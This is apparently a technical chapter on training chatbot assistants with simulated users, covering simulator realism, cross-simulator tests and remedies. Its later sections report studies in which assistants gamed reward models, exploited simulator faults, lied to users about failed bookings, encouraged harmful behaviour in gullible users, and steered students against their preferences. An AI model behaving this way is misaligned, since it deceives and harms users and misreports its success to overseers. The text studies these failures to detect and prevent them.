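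Writing was also a favourable subject, because creative writing and editing were among the WildBench tasks where the trained simulator had helped most. The result may not carry over to mathematics, where the simulator had shown no benefit on WildBench, or to customer service for a shop with a refund rule. Suh and colleagues doubt that their simulator would suit τ-bench, because it was trained on open-ended requests and handles long instructions poorly.

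In the side-by-side design, each assistant had to continue a conversation that the other had partly written, so the study compares replies more than complete conversations. A good early question helps the assistant that asked it only if the participant picks that question, and then both assistants can use the answer. This could hide some of the advantage of training on whole conversations.

The assistants were all small Qwen2.5 models, the simulators came from the same family, and all the conversations were in English. A stronger assistant may already cope with vague or awkward follow-up messages and so gain less from training with a realistic simulator.

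### Testing with a different simulator

Studies with people are too slow and costly to repeat for every version of an assistant. A cheaper check is *cross-simulator evaluation*, in which the assistant talks to simulators it did not train with. Its advantage over other assistants should shrink if it has learned the habits of one simulator rather than how to serve users in general.

Suh and colleagues tested every assistant with all four simulators and with a fifth that none of the assistants had trained with. The fifth was trained on other WildChat conversations, mostly with newer assistants. The table shows the average reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Each column is one assistant, named after the simulator it trained with.

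| Tested with | Starting model | Plain | Real opening | Personas | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play, real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play, personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Trained simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second trained simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

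Only scores in the same row are directly comparable, because some simulated users are easier to satisfy than others. In the first row, the plain role-play assistant scores 88.5, almost the same as the best assistant's 88.7. With the trained simulator, it falls 9.6 points behind. A developer who tested it only with the simulator it was trained with could not detect this weakness.

The assistant from the trained simulator leads in every row, including the three with role-play users it had not encountered in training. The first three rows are better evidence that it learned something general than its six-point lead in the last row, because the second trained simulator is closely related to the one it trained with.

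Cross-simulator evaluation ranked the assistants in the same order as people did, where the two tests overlap, but it exaggerated the gains. The plain role-play assistant scored about 12 points higher than the starting model with both trained simulators, but people preferred neither. The tasks differed, which may explain some of the gap. A more worrying possibility is that the evaluation changed the user but kept the reward from training, so an assistant that had learned to produce what the graders reward would still have scored well. A developer who changes the simulator for a test should probably change the grader too.

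#### A gap that grows with length

Suh and colleagues also tested two assistants in conversations of different lengths, one produced with the trained simulator and the other with role-play that began from a real opening. When the role-play simulator played the user, both assistants' scores stayed roughly flat as conversations got longer. When the trained simulator played the user, both scores fell, and the role-play assistant's fell more steeply, so the gap widened.

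One explanation is that the role-play simulator's follow-up messages are orderly and cooperative, so its assistant is never trained on the messages that real users send when a conversation runs long. Another is that the simulated users decide when to leave. The score for a given length is averaged over the conversations that ended there, and the long ones may have been difficult from the start, so the widening gap could reflect harder requests as well as problems that build up during the conversation. In the study with people, who all had to continue for at least five turns, the assistant from the trained simulator also tended to win more often in later turns, but the intervals for single turns are wide.

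### Larger simulators

To see whether a better model would improve a role-play simulator, Suh and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-14B in the persona version with the newer Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. They also fine-tuned simulators of three sizes. The table shows how often the resulting assistants beat the starting model on WildBench.

| Simulator | Role-play with personas | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 67.9% |
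| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.3% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | – | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.3% | – |

Better role-play models did not produce significantly better assistants. Among the trained simulators, going from 7 to 14 billion parameters made little difference, but the 32-billion-parameter version was clearly more useful. The assistant trained with it beat the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter version 56.8% of the time.

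Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger prompted model writes more fluently without becoming more typical of real users. Fine-tuning lets a larger model use its extra capacity to learn what users write and how often. The perplexity figures fit this account. On user messages held out of training, the three fine-tuned simulators scored 4.85, 4.22 and 4.01, from smallest to largest. The larger simulators therefore predicted real messages better, as expected if they were learning the distribution $q$ and not just good prose.

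#### Can resemblance predict usefulness?

If a simulator's likeness to real users predicted its usefulness for training, developers could choose one without training an assistant for each candidate. Suh and colleagues tested nine measures of likeness by having each simulator write the next message in recorded conversations and comparing it with the real one. Ranking the simulators by closeness in meaning, spread of message lengths or ending the conversation at the right time gave roughly the same order as ranking their assistants by WildBench score, but ranking them by average word length or capitalisation did not.

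This is weak evidence that any single measure predicts usefulness. The simulators fall into two groups, and the trained ones are both more useful and closer to people on most of the nine measures. Any measure that separates the two groups will seem to predict usefulness, even if it has nothing to do with why one simulator produces better assistants than another. A measure can help with the harder choice between two trained simulators only if it ranks simulators correctly within that group.

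### Training without a simulator

Real logs can train an assistant without a simulated user. Suh and colleagues trained a static-context assistant this way on WildChat for comparison, and it did surprisingly well. On WildBench, it beat the starting model 67.9% of the time and the three role-play assistants between 57.3% and 63.0% of the time. It tied with the assistant from the trained simulator, winning 49.3% of the time. WildBench suits static training because it also uses single replies to recorded histories, and it doesn't measure how well an assistant steers a conversation.

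In live conversations, the assistant from the trained simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than the static assistant with all five simulators. The static assistant did about as well as the persona assistant when the users were role-played, and 4.1 points better when the user was the second trained simulator. People did not try the static assistant.

These results make role-play simulators look like a poor choice for a developer who already has good logs. Static training uses the same logs, costs less because no second model has to write the user's side, and gave better results on WildBench. A trained simulator's measured advantage over static training is one or two points in conversations with simulated users, so the case for building one is weaker than the 68.4% figure suggests. The advantage would be larger if the assistant's main job were to ask questions or hold firm under pressure,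 because in static training the assistant never gets the user's answer or second complaint. A developer without logs can't use static training or train a simulator, and would have to start with role-play.

### MIMESIS

MIMESIS, which Phan and colleagues published in October 2026, is a simulator designed for training agents. Its two versions, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, are based on Qwen3.5 and trained in three stages.

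In the first stage, the model learns to predict users' messages from 21.2 million examples in 62 collections of conversations. The second stage uses ThoughtTrace, a set of 2,155 conversations with users' reported thoughts, which Phan and colleagues had searched for difficult behaviour. The model learns to write the user's thought before each message, and the assistant receives only the message. Training on messages alone largely stopped the model from reasoning. On one test, the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 25.7% and recovered only to 36.0% after reinforcement learning, while the version trained on users' thoughts scored 63.0%.

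The third stage is reinforcement learning on 23 simulation tasks and the customer-support task that rewards the 13 difficult behaviours. Four of these, described earlier, are unstated standards, added requirements, unanswered questions and persistent requests. The other nine are blaming the assistant for missing details the user never gave, switching topics, piling on restrictions, asserting something false, expressing impatience without explaining the problem, abandoning a request, contradicting oneself, asking for too much at once and belittling the assistant.

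#### Matching the difficulty of real users

Phan and colleagues argue that a training simulator should make tasks about as difficult as people do. They ran GPT-5.5 as the agent on τ-bench with human and simulated customers. Its success rate was 63.6% with people, but 82.4% to 84.4% when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer. The untrained Qwen3.5 models made the tasks harder, with a success rate about 15 points lower than with people. With every purpose-built simulator, the rate was within 10.3 points of the rate with people.

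The 63.6% figure for human users may come from conversations with a different agent. The earlier study behind the User-Sim Index obtained the same figure with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If Phan and colleagues reused those conversations, some of the extra success with frontier models as simulated users may be due to GPT-5.5 being the better agent. GPT-5.5 might also do better than 63.6% with people, in which case the simulators that match this figure would be more difficult than real users. The earlier study did find that most prompted models made tasks easier than people did for the same agent, so it is more certain that these simulators are too easy than by how much.

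#### Agents trained with MIMESIS

Phan and colleagues then trained an agent, Qwen3-8B, with either GPT-5.5 or the larger MIMESIS model as the user, keeping the method otherwise the same. Training covered five kinds of task, including travel planning, persuasion and τ-bench, and testing added three more. Averaged over tests with nine other models as the user, the untrained agent scored 18.5, the one trained with GPT-5.5 scored 26.1 and the one trained with MIMESIS scored 29.5.

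The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine. It led by 4.3 points with GPT-5.6, even though the agent trained with GPT-5.5 might have been expected to have an advantage there. Its smallest lead, 1.5 points, was with Claude Opus 5, which refused to play one of the roles, so every agent scored zero on those tasks.

The gains varied by task. On FunctionGym, the agent trained with GPT-5.5 averaged 6.3 over the nine users, and the agent trained with MIMESIS averaged 20.5. On the τ-bench tasks, which are closest to the shop's, the averages were 14.1 and 15.6, and the agent trained with MIMESIS did worse with two of the nine users. On this evidence, a shop could not expect much from switching from GPT-5.5 to MIMESIS.

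None of these tests used people. Testing with nine unfamiliar simulators is a broader check than testing with one, but Suh and colleagues' plain role-play assistant also improved with unfamiliar simulators and showed no improvement with human participants. Phan and colleagues also did not train an agent with a version of MIMESIS that lacked the 13 behaviours, so how much the behaviours contributed to the agents' scores is unknown. The behaviours did make the simulator more like real users on three benchmarks.

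### Using the simulator's private assessment

A simulator that writes down its thoughts can also help the assistant learn from them. In Phan and colleagues' *coached self-distillation*, a coaching model reads the simulator's private thought and next message, then writes a short note on how the agent's previous reply could have been better. A copy of the agent reads the note and recalculates the probability of each token in that reply. If the agent gave a token probability $p$ and the coached copy gives it $p'$, the token gets the weight

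$$
g = \sigma\bigl(5 \log(p'/p)\bigr)
$$

and training raises the probability of tokens in proportion to their weights. A token whose probability stays the same has a weight of 0.5. If the note raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.3, the weight is 0.88, and if the note lowers it to 0.1, the weight is 0.03. For a reply that refuses the refund at once, the note might say that the customer expected a question about the date, so the words of the refusal would get little support.

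This term supplements the ordinary reward and counts for a hundredth as much in the loss. With it, the average score over the nine users rose from 29.5 to 31.1. When in use, the agent never receives notes or private thoughts.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* goes further and replaces the grader with the simulator's own assessment. Before each message, the simulator privately rates the last reply from 1 to 5, and the average rating over the conversation becomes the assistant's reward. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with 4-billion-parameter simulators, in conversations of up to three turns that began with a real user's message. When they used a separate grader, it had 14 billion parameters. The table gives the share of WildBench requirements the assistant met and the computation used for the whole training run.

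| Simulator | Source of reward | Requirements met | Computation (10¹⁹ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 28.8% | – |
| Prompted | Grader | 39.8% | 5.3 |
| Prompted | Its own ratings | 40.5% | 2.1 |
| Trained on messages | Grader | 40.6% | 5.3 |
| Trained with assessments | Grader | 41.1% | 5.5 |
| Trained with assessments | Its own ratings | 41.4% | 2.5 |

The clearest result is that training without a separate grader took less than half the computation and produced assistants that were at least as good. The differences between simulators are much less certain, because the best and worst of the trained assistants are only 1.6 points apart. The reported variation of up to one point either way comes from sampling each finished assistant's answers three times, and training the assistants again could change the scores by more.

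The grader made a much larger difference than the simulator. When the researchers replaced the grader with a 3-billion-parameter model, the assistants met only 32.5% of requirements with the prompted simulator and 34.8% with the one trained on assessments. Both scores fell by more than six points, several times the difference between the two simulators. A developer with a weak grader should probably improve it before working on the simulator.

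The results are also somewhat at odds with those of Suh and colleagues. Their smaller assistant started from the same model as the one here, and on WildBench it met 42.9% of requirements after training with the trained simulator and 37.8% after role-play with a real opening, a difference of 5.1 points. Here the corresponding difference is 0.8. The gap may be smaller because the conversations are shorter, with at most two simulator messages each compared with four in theirs, or because the simulators are smaller. The advantage of training a simulator on real users' messages seems to depend on details that neither study varied systematically.

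### Would a harder user train better?

The studies so far favour realistic simulators, but those simulators were also more difficult for the assistant. In Suh and colleagues' cross-simulator table, the starting model scored 68.5 with plain role-play, 63.3 with a real opening, 63.1 with personas and 60.9 with the trained simulator. The lower the starting model's score with a simulator, the more useful that simulator was on WildBench. Perhaps the trained simulator helped because it was difficult, and an unrealistic one of the same difficulty would have done as well, or a harder one better.

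There is a good reason to take this seriously. GRPO learns only from groups of rollouts whose scores differ. If the assistant succeeds with probability $p$ in each of eight independent rollouts, the chance that the group contains both successes and failures is

$$
1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8
$$

Phan and colleagues found a success rate of about 83% with frontier models as users. If all tasks were equally hard, 77% of groups at that rate would be informative, meaning they contain both successes and failures. At a success rate of 64%, that rises to 97%. A more difficult simulated user can therefore provide more training signal, whether or not it is realistic. Too much difficulty reduces the signal, since only 34% of groups would be informative at a success rate of 5%.

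Results from Suh and colleagues weakly suggest that difficulty is not the whole explanation. Adding a real opening lowered the starting model's score by 5.2 points and raised the eventual win rate by 4.5. Going from personas to the trained simulator lowered the score by only 2.2 points but raised the win rate by 7.1. If only difficulty mattered, the first change should have raised the win rate more than the second. However, the comparison covers only four simulators, and a point of reward may not mean the same thing with different users.

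What makes the simulated user difficult also matters, because practice with a simulator that is harder than real customers can make the assistant worse. Suppose the refund assistant scores 0.75 if it asks for the purchase date and the customer gives it, 0.25 if it asks and the customer doesn't, and 0.50 if it refuses at once. If 90% of real customers answer, asking averages 0.70 and is the better policy. If the simulated customer answers only 20% of the time, asking averages 0.35, so training teaches the assistant to refuse at once, which scores only 0.50 with real customers.

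Small prompted models may be difficult in this unhelpful way. The untrained Qwen3.5 models made τ-bench harder than people did, but Phan and colleagues did not use them to train an agent. Models of similar size often confuse their goals or contradict their instructions, and an assistant can't learn much from failing to help a simulated customer who has forgotten her goal. The co-trained health coach's lead over GPT-5.5 almost disappeared with two unfamiliar clients, which suggests that training users to be difficult is also risky.

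A developer could separate the two explanations by choosing a realistic and an unrealistic simulator with which the starting model earns the same average score, training one assistant with each, and having people compare the two assistants. Neither Suh and colleagues nor Phan and colleagues matched their simulators this way. Until someone does, a shop that wants harder practice could base more of its simulated customers on the difficult conversations in its own logs, which raises the difficulty without inventing behaviour its customers never show.

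## When the assistant exploits the simulator

GRPO reinforces whatever earns a higher score with the simulated user, including replies that succeed only because the simulator behaves oddly. Suppose the shop's assistant starts answering objections with "I've passed your concerns to our senior team." The simulated customer thanks it and leaves, although her instructions allow a second objection. Before this, the assistant kept to the refund rule after 90% of first objections but only half of second ones, so it passed criterion (c) with 45% of the customers who objected twice. Now these customers stop after one objection, so the assistant passes with 90% of them, even though it is no better at keeping to the rule.

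This is *simulator exploitation*, in which the assistant earns a higher training score through a fault in the simulator rather than by serving users better. The assistant need not intend this. If the phrase turns up by chance in a few rollouts, training makes it more common because those rollouts score well.

Three other problems can produce the same rising score:

- *Narrow learning.* The assistant serves its simulated users well but has had too little practice with other kinds. It may handle customers who give their order number at once and stumble when one doesn't.
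- *Gaming the grader.* The assistant writes things that impress the grader whatever the user does, such as citing "our policy" in every reply.
- *Manipulating the user.* The assistant gets real people to behave in ways that raise its score and leave them worse off.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes exploiting the evaluator from exploiting the environment, meaning interfering with the systems through which the evaluation takes place. Exploiting a simulated user can fall into both categories, because the simulated user is part of the environment when it writes the customer's next message and is also the evaluator if the developer uses its satisfaction as the reward.

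### Telling the causes apart

A developer can investigate by making one change at a time: replacing the simulator, replacing the grader, or having people play the user. In the table, a *gain* is how much higher the trained assistant scores than the starting model with the same user and grader.

| Cause of the higher score | New simulator | New grader | People as users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better service | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain remains, and people are better off |
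| Narrow learning | Gain shrinks | Gain remains | Gain shrinks |
| Simulator exploitation | Gain shrinks, unless the new simulator has the same fault | Gain remains | Gain shrinks |
| Gaming the grader | Gain remains | Gain shrinks | People notice no improvement |
| Manipulating the user | Gain may remain | Gain may remain | Gain remains, but people are worse off |

Raw scores can mislead here because some simulators are harder than others. *GenTUS* (2022), which introduces a neural simulator of that name, reports that a policy trained with an older, hand-written simulator succeeded in 78% of dialogues with that simulator but only 50% with GenTUS. A policy trained with GenTUS itself succeeded in only 53% of dialogues with GenTUS, so most of the 28-point drop came from GenTUS being a more difficult user, not from a failure to generalise.

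Replacing the simulator cannot distinguish narrow learning from exploitation, because the gain shrinks in both cases. To tell them apart, the developer has to find out how the assistant earned its points with the original simulator. She can read the conversations and judge whether the assistant would have served a real customer well. She can also use branching to test a particular suspicion.

#### The refund phrase

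The developer runs 100 branches from a prefix that ends with the customer's first objection. In 50 of them, the assistant's reply contains the phrase about the senior team, and the other 50 use the same reply without the phrase. If the customer objects again in 30 of the branches without the phrase and in none of those with it, the phrase is stopping her from objecting again.

The developer then has a different base model play the customer. If the new customer keeps pressing, the pass rate for (c) will fall back towards 45%. Fifty conversations with each simulator are enough to detect a gap between 90% and 45%, because the standard error of the difference is about eight percentage points. A new grader reading the original transcripts would still award the point, because the assistant did keep to the rule for as long as the customer pressed. Together, these results would suggest that the problem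 is in the simulator, not the grader.

If real customers keep pressing after hearing the phrase, it exploits a fault that only the simulator has. If they stop, the developer has to check whether a senior team really does review complaints. If one does, telling the customer so is good service. If nobody reads them, the assistant has deceived her into giving up, and a grader who sees only the conversation will still give it full marks. A human test that ends with the conversation would also miss the deception, so the shop should contact participants again after they have found out what happened to their complaints.

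*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tests whether the policy can predict the simulator's verdict. Its simulator reads a written plan and records the actions it would involve. The researchers collected 441 pairs of plans written by the policy. Both plans in a pair were for the same prompt and came from the same stage of training, but only one had a positive outcome score. The researchers showed the policy each pair in both orders and asked which plan would score higher. It couldn't reliably tell, which they take as evidence that it had not simply learned the simulator's preferences.

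That evidence is fairly weak for a case like the refund phrase. Reinforcement learning can make a phrase more likely without making the model able to explain why it works or predict that it will. A policy that could predict the verdicts would deserve a closer look, but failing to predict them doesn't rule out that a policy is exploiting the simulator.

Suh and colleagues come closest to applying all three tests to one set of assistants, but their tasks changed along with the users and graders. It's therefore unclear whether exploitation, narrow learning or the grader explains why the plain role-play assistant's gains didn't carry over to people.

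### A controlled run with no grader to game

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the language-model grader with a program. Each of its roughly 20,000 generated customer-service tasks has a starting database and a target database. The program compares the database the assistant leaves behind with the target, ignoring technical details such as record numbers and timestamps. The company's rules are built into the database, which rejects any change they forbid. In the shop, it would reject a refund on the 41-day-old kettle, however the conversation went.

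The method can also reward partial progress. If $D_t$ is the number of database rows that still differ from the target after step $t$, and $D_0$ is the number at the start, progress is

$$
P_t = 1 - \frac{\min(D_t, D_0)}{D_0}
$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The reward for a step is the change in $P$, with a penalty if the step breaks a rule. Suppose the target requires two new records, one for store credit and one for the complaint. Issuing the credit raises progress from 0 to 0.5, and recording the complaint raises it to 1. Polite phrases have no direct effect on this reward.

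The assistant depends on the simulated user for information, so the simulated user can affect the outcome. Zeng and colleagues suggest that an assistant might learn to phrase its questions so that a particular simulator gives extra hints.

To test this, they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a subset of the tasks, without the preliminary fine-tuning they used for their main models. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user, in one run at a sampling temperature of 0.1, which makes its messages nearly the same each time, and in the other at 1.0. They tested the assistants throughout training on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the user.

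| Simulator temperature in training | Training reward | Tested with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tested with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Higher, and rose faster | No decline | Retail score peaked around steps 600 to 700, then fell sharply |
| 1.0 | Lower | No decline | Stable or improving, and eventually higher |

A developer who looked only at the training reward would have picked the wrong assistant. The low-temperature assistant kept its score with DeepSeek-V3.2 but lost it with GPT-4.1, so training had not simply broken the model. It also could not have been flattering a grader, because the reward came from a database.

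Zeng and colleagues call the effect "user-simulator hacking", but they don't identify a phrase or habit that drew favourable responses from DeepSeek-V3.2. The assistant may instead have learned too narrowly, since training for hundreds of steps with one nearly deterministic user may just make it worse at understanding anyone who writes differently. The higher training reward doesn't prove hacking either, because a simulator at low temperature probably makes fewer random mistakes, such as giving a wrong order number, and so makes tasks easier to complete honestly.

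This single ablation also cannot show that variety helped, because temperature changes the variety of the user's messages, their error rate and the difficulty of the task at once. Zeng and colleagues report only two temperatures, one training simulator and one unfamiliar test user, apparently with one run for each setting. The clearest decline was in retail, and GPT-4.1 is a model, not a person. The experiment is good evidence that an assistant can keep improving with its own simulator while getting worse with another, but repeating it with several seeds and swapping the two user models would make the evidence much stronger.

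The ablation is also a good reason to check the paper's main result with another simulated user. The best LOGIGEN model scored 79.5% on τ²-bench, up from 40.7% for the model it started from, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both the training and that test. Many of the competing models' scores came from tests with GPT-4.1 as the user. The LOGIGEN model was trained at the safer temperature of 1.0, so its score may well hold up with another user.

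### The spoken-dialogue precedent

Spoken dialogue researchers had found much the same pattern by 2005. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues trained flight-booking systems with three statistical models of callers, all built from the same 697 real dialogues. The simplest, the bigram model, based each caller response only on what the system had just said, so its callers had no consistent goal. The most sophisticated, the Pietquin model, also represented the caller's goal, memory and satisfaction.

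A system earned 25 points for each of four pieces of information it obtained, such as the destination, and another 25 for confirming each one. It lost a point for every action. The system trained with the bigram model scored 129.9 when tested with that model, 20% more than the best hand-written system had scored with real callers. It scored only 62.9 when tested with the Pietquin model.

All three trained systems scored about the same with the bigram model as the test user, so testing with a weak simulator could not identify the weak system. The systems trained with better models did well with all the simulated callers. The hand-written systems' scores came from real calls and the trained systems' scores from simulated ones, so they are not directly comparable. The 62.9 is also a raw score with a different user, but difficulty alone doesn't explain it, because the other two systems did better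 with the Pietquin model.

Later studies reached similar conclusions. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) tested six systems with six simulators, using 200 dialogues per combination. The systems usually did best with the simulator they had trained with. People preferred the system with the best average across all six simulators, which is encouraging for cross-simulator evaluation. In *ConvLab-3* (2022), a policy trained with a hand-written simulator excelled only with that simulator, while one trained with GenTUS did best with both neural simulators and only slightly worse with the hand-written one.

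These studies mostly measured success rates and didn't check whether policies exploited the simulator. They show that policies can fail with a different user, but such failures can have causes other than exploitation.

### When the conversation is simulated but the grader is at fault

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used a model acting as a clinical counsellor to test whether a grader is harder to game in live conversation, where bad habits might become more obvious as they accumulate. Their reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences, so a high score meant that a psychologist would probably like the reply.

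The counsellor was first trained on single replies to recorded conversations. The reward model's score kept rising, but the score on MindEval, a separate test of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. Scores from two other judging models also fell. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and many replies ended with a question that offered two options. Neither habit is harmful in one reply, but repeating them in every reply makes the counsellor sound formulaic.

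Baldo and colleagues then had the counsellor continue its own conversations. Each rollout started from a real conversation and added up to four new counsellor replies, with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash playing the patient between them. The reward model now had access to the counsellor's earlier replies and could have penalised the repetition, but it did not penalise it enough to help. MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and the counsellor developed some of the same habits.

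By the tests above, this is gaming the grader, since the extra points came from the reward model's preferences and not from anything the simulated patient did. MindEval changes the conversations as well as the grader, so the test does not fully isolate the grader's effect. But the same habits appeared when there was no simulated patient, so a better patient simulator would probably not have fixed the problem.

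Their remedy, *Dynalize*, looks for new tricks during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent rollouts with their scores, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour, and writes a penalty for one of them. In single-reply training, a reply that triggers $n$ of the current penalties then earns

$$
r = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5n
$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score. With Dynalize, the counsellor trained on single replies ended at 3.80 on MindEval instead of 3.37. The MindEval score also stayed high in the simulated conversations.

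The same idea could work for simulator exploitation. The reviewing model would look for phrases after which simulated customers become unusually agreeable, and the developer could test each one by branching. Baldo and colleagues point out that their method can only find tricks that have already appeared, and the adapted version would have the same limitation.

### Learning to manipulate gullible users

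In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) deliberately made the simulated users exploitable. They trained Llama-3-8B on these users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the user was also the grader. Conversations had only one or two rounds.

In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel. In another, the assistant learned to encourage users who wanted to return to drugs or violence, because they rewarded it for doing so. Similar behaviour emerged with other models of up to 27 billion parameters.

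Williams and colleagues mixed gullible users, whose descriptions suggested that they depended on the chatbot and were easily convinced, with others who rewarded good advice. In the most worrying result, the assistant learned to recognise the gullible users and behave badly only with them, even when they made up just 2% of users. Its average behaviour and its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity hardly changed.

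Whether this counts as manipulating the user or exploiting the simulator depends on whether people like the 2% exist. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of users plausibly respond this way, but they ran no tests with people, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They acknowledge that one of their settings is unrealistic. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. That study makes it likely that the basic mechanism carries over to people, but not that the extreme behaviour does.

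Attempts to prevent the manipulation had mixed results. Adding safety data improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training set. Discarding conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of travelling. Similarly, if the shop banned the phrase about the senior team, the assistant could find another way to make customers give up.

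#### Steering users towards a type

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a subtler case in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*. Their method, CURIO, gives an assistant extra reward for learning about the user. The assistant plays a teacher, and the simulated student has a hidden preference for either stories or hands-on activities. After each exchange, a classifier uses the conversation to estimate the probability of each preference.

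One version of the reward pays for certainty, whether or not the classifier is right. With two types and a probability $p$ for stories, the reward for an exchange is the fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$
H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)
$$

Suppose the student prefers stories and the classifier starts at 50%. If the teacher asks what the student prefers and the classifier moves to 90% for stories, the reward is 0.37. The reward is the same if the teacher insists on hands-on activities, the student goes along, and the classifier moves to 90% for hands-on. The teacher can thus get the same reward by making the student look like a certain type as by finding out what the student wants.

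Wan and colleagues found that the teacher trained with this reward showed what they call "controlling behavior". It did best with hands-on students and worst with those who preferred stories. In an example conversation, it kept proposing hands-on activities after the student had asked for stories. They instead rewarded the increase in the probability of the student's *true* type, so the honest question gets a reward of +0.4 and the steering gets −0.4. This is possible because a simulated student's true type is known during training, an advantage of simulated users over logs.

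A different reward made conversations longer. If the teacher receives $p - 0.5$ after every turn and the classifier already gives $p = 0.9$, each extra turn adds 0.4 even if it teaches nothing. Rewarding only the change in $p$ removes this incentive, because the changes over a conversation add up to the final probability minus the first. Both faults came from the reward, not the student, though a student who refused to go along with the wrong style would have reduced the reward for steering.

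### Would more varied simulators prevent exploitation?

Zeng and colleagues conclude that more diverse simulators are the key to preventing exploitation. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) relies on a related idea, namely that a policy which does well with every simulator probably trained with a diverse and realistic one and should therefore do better with people. Spelled out, the case for variety has five steps:

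1. A trick works because a simulator responds to it in a predictable way.
2. Different simulators have different faults, so a trick that works with one fails with the rest.
3. The policy can't tell which simulator it is talking to, so it can't save a trick for the ones that fall for it.
4. The trick therefore earns less on average than good service, and training removes it.
5. A policy without such tricks serves people better.

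The second step is the weakest, because today's simulators share faults. Phan and colleagues found that on τ-bench, customers played by frontier models from three companies all made the agent's job easier than people did. If all the shop's simulated customers are too agreeable, the phrase about the senior team may silence them all.

Averaging over more simulators doesn't remove an error they all share. Suppose every simulator overstates the value of a reply by 0.20 because its customers are too agreeable, and also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.20. Averaging over four simulators reduces the standard deviation of the independent error to 0.10, and averaging over a hundred reduces it to 0.02, but the shared error stays at 0.20. Testing with another simulator whose customers are too agreeable would not reveal the shared error, so the assistant could pass a cross-simulator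 evaluation and still fail with people.

The third step fails if the simulators are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues' assistant identified 2% of users from their descriptions and adapted to them. One base model might write long, tidy paragraphs while another opens every message with "Hi there", and a policy that detects the difference could learn a separate way to exploit each. Varying the personas within each base model and copying first messages from real logs would make the simulators harder to recognise.

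Even if steps 2 and 3 hold, step 4 assumes that a trick costs something when it fails. Suppose the phrase works with one of four simulators, where it raises the pass rate for (c) by 0.45, and makes no difference with the others. It still adds 0.11 on average, so training still favours it. If a fraction $f$ of simulated users fall for a trick that gains $g$, and it costs $k$ with the rest, the trick pays whenever

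$$
f g > (1 - f)k
$$

With $f = 0.25$ and $g = 0.45$, training would discourage the phrase only if the penalty exceeded 0.15. The shop could impose that penalty by adding a criterion against promising a review that will not happen. This would work better than adding simulators, because it would keep the phrase from raising the score even with customers who believe it.

The last step has some direct support. Chopra and colleagues trained agents with varied personas selected to resemble real users, and those agents did better with live participants. The variety came from observed human behaviour, not from a higher temperature. Variety seems most useful when it includes users who resist the particular things ordinary simulators accept.

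### Remedies

Zeng and colleagues propose building simulators from several base models but have not tested this. It should stop an assistant from relying on phrases that one model favours, probably more reliably than raising the temperature would. But developers should choose simulators by behaviour rather than by company. In the refund case, two prompted assistants from different companies may add less than one prompted assistant and one simulator whose script requires it to object twice.

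**Held-out simulators.** Keeping one simulator out of training can reveal exploitation early, though it doesn't prevent it. In the LOGIGEN ablation, a developer who tested regularly with GPT-4.1 could have stopped the low-temperature run before its retail score collapsed. If she uses the held-out simulator to choose when to stop, she needs another for the final test, because the chosen version may have scored well partly by chance. The held-out simulator must also lack the suspected fault, so she can't rely on another agreeable assistant model.

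**Retraining the simulator as the policy changes.** The phrase about the senior team may be missing from the simulator's training data because earlier assistants never used it. Retraining would teach the simulator how customers respond to the phrase only if the shop has collected real responses to the new assistant, since the old logs would not contain it. Wang and colleagues recommend calibrating the simulator, but they freeze it before they train the policy, so their method does not deal with faults that appear later.

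One round of retraining may not be enough. To correct the habits they had found, Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs of replies to their reward model's training data. The counsellor trained with the new reward model developed mostly different habits, and its MindEval score again rose and then fell. The original and retrained reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out preferences, 78.5% and 78.6%, so this standard test did not reveal the new habits. Gul and colleagues had more success by retraining their discriminator every 25 steps while a simulator was learning to fool it. This is harder to do with a user simulator, because people must respond to the latest assistant, whereas a discriminator can easily be retrained on the simulator's latest output.

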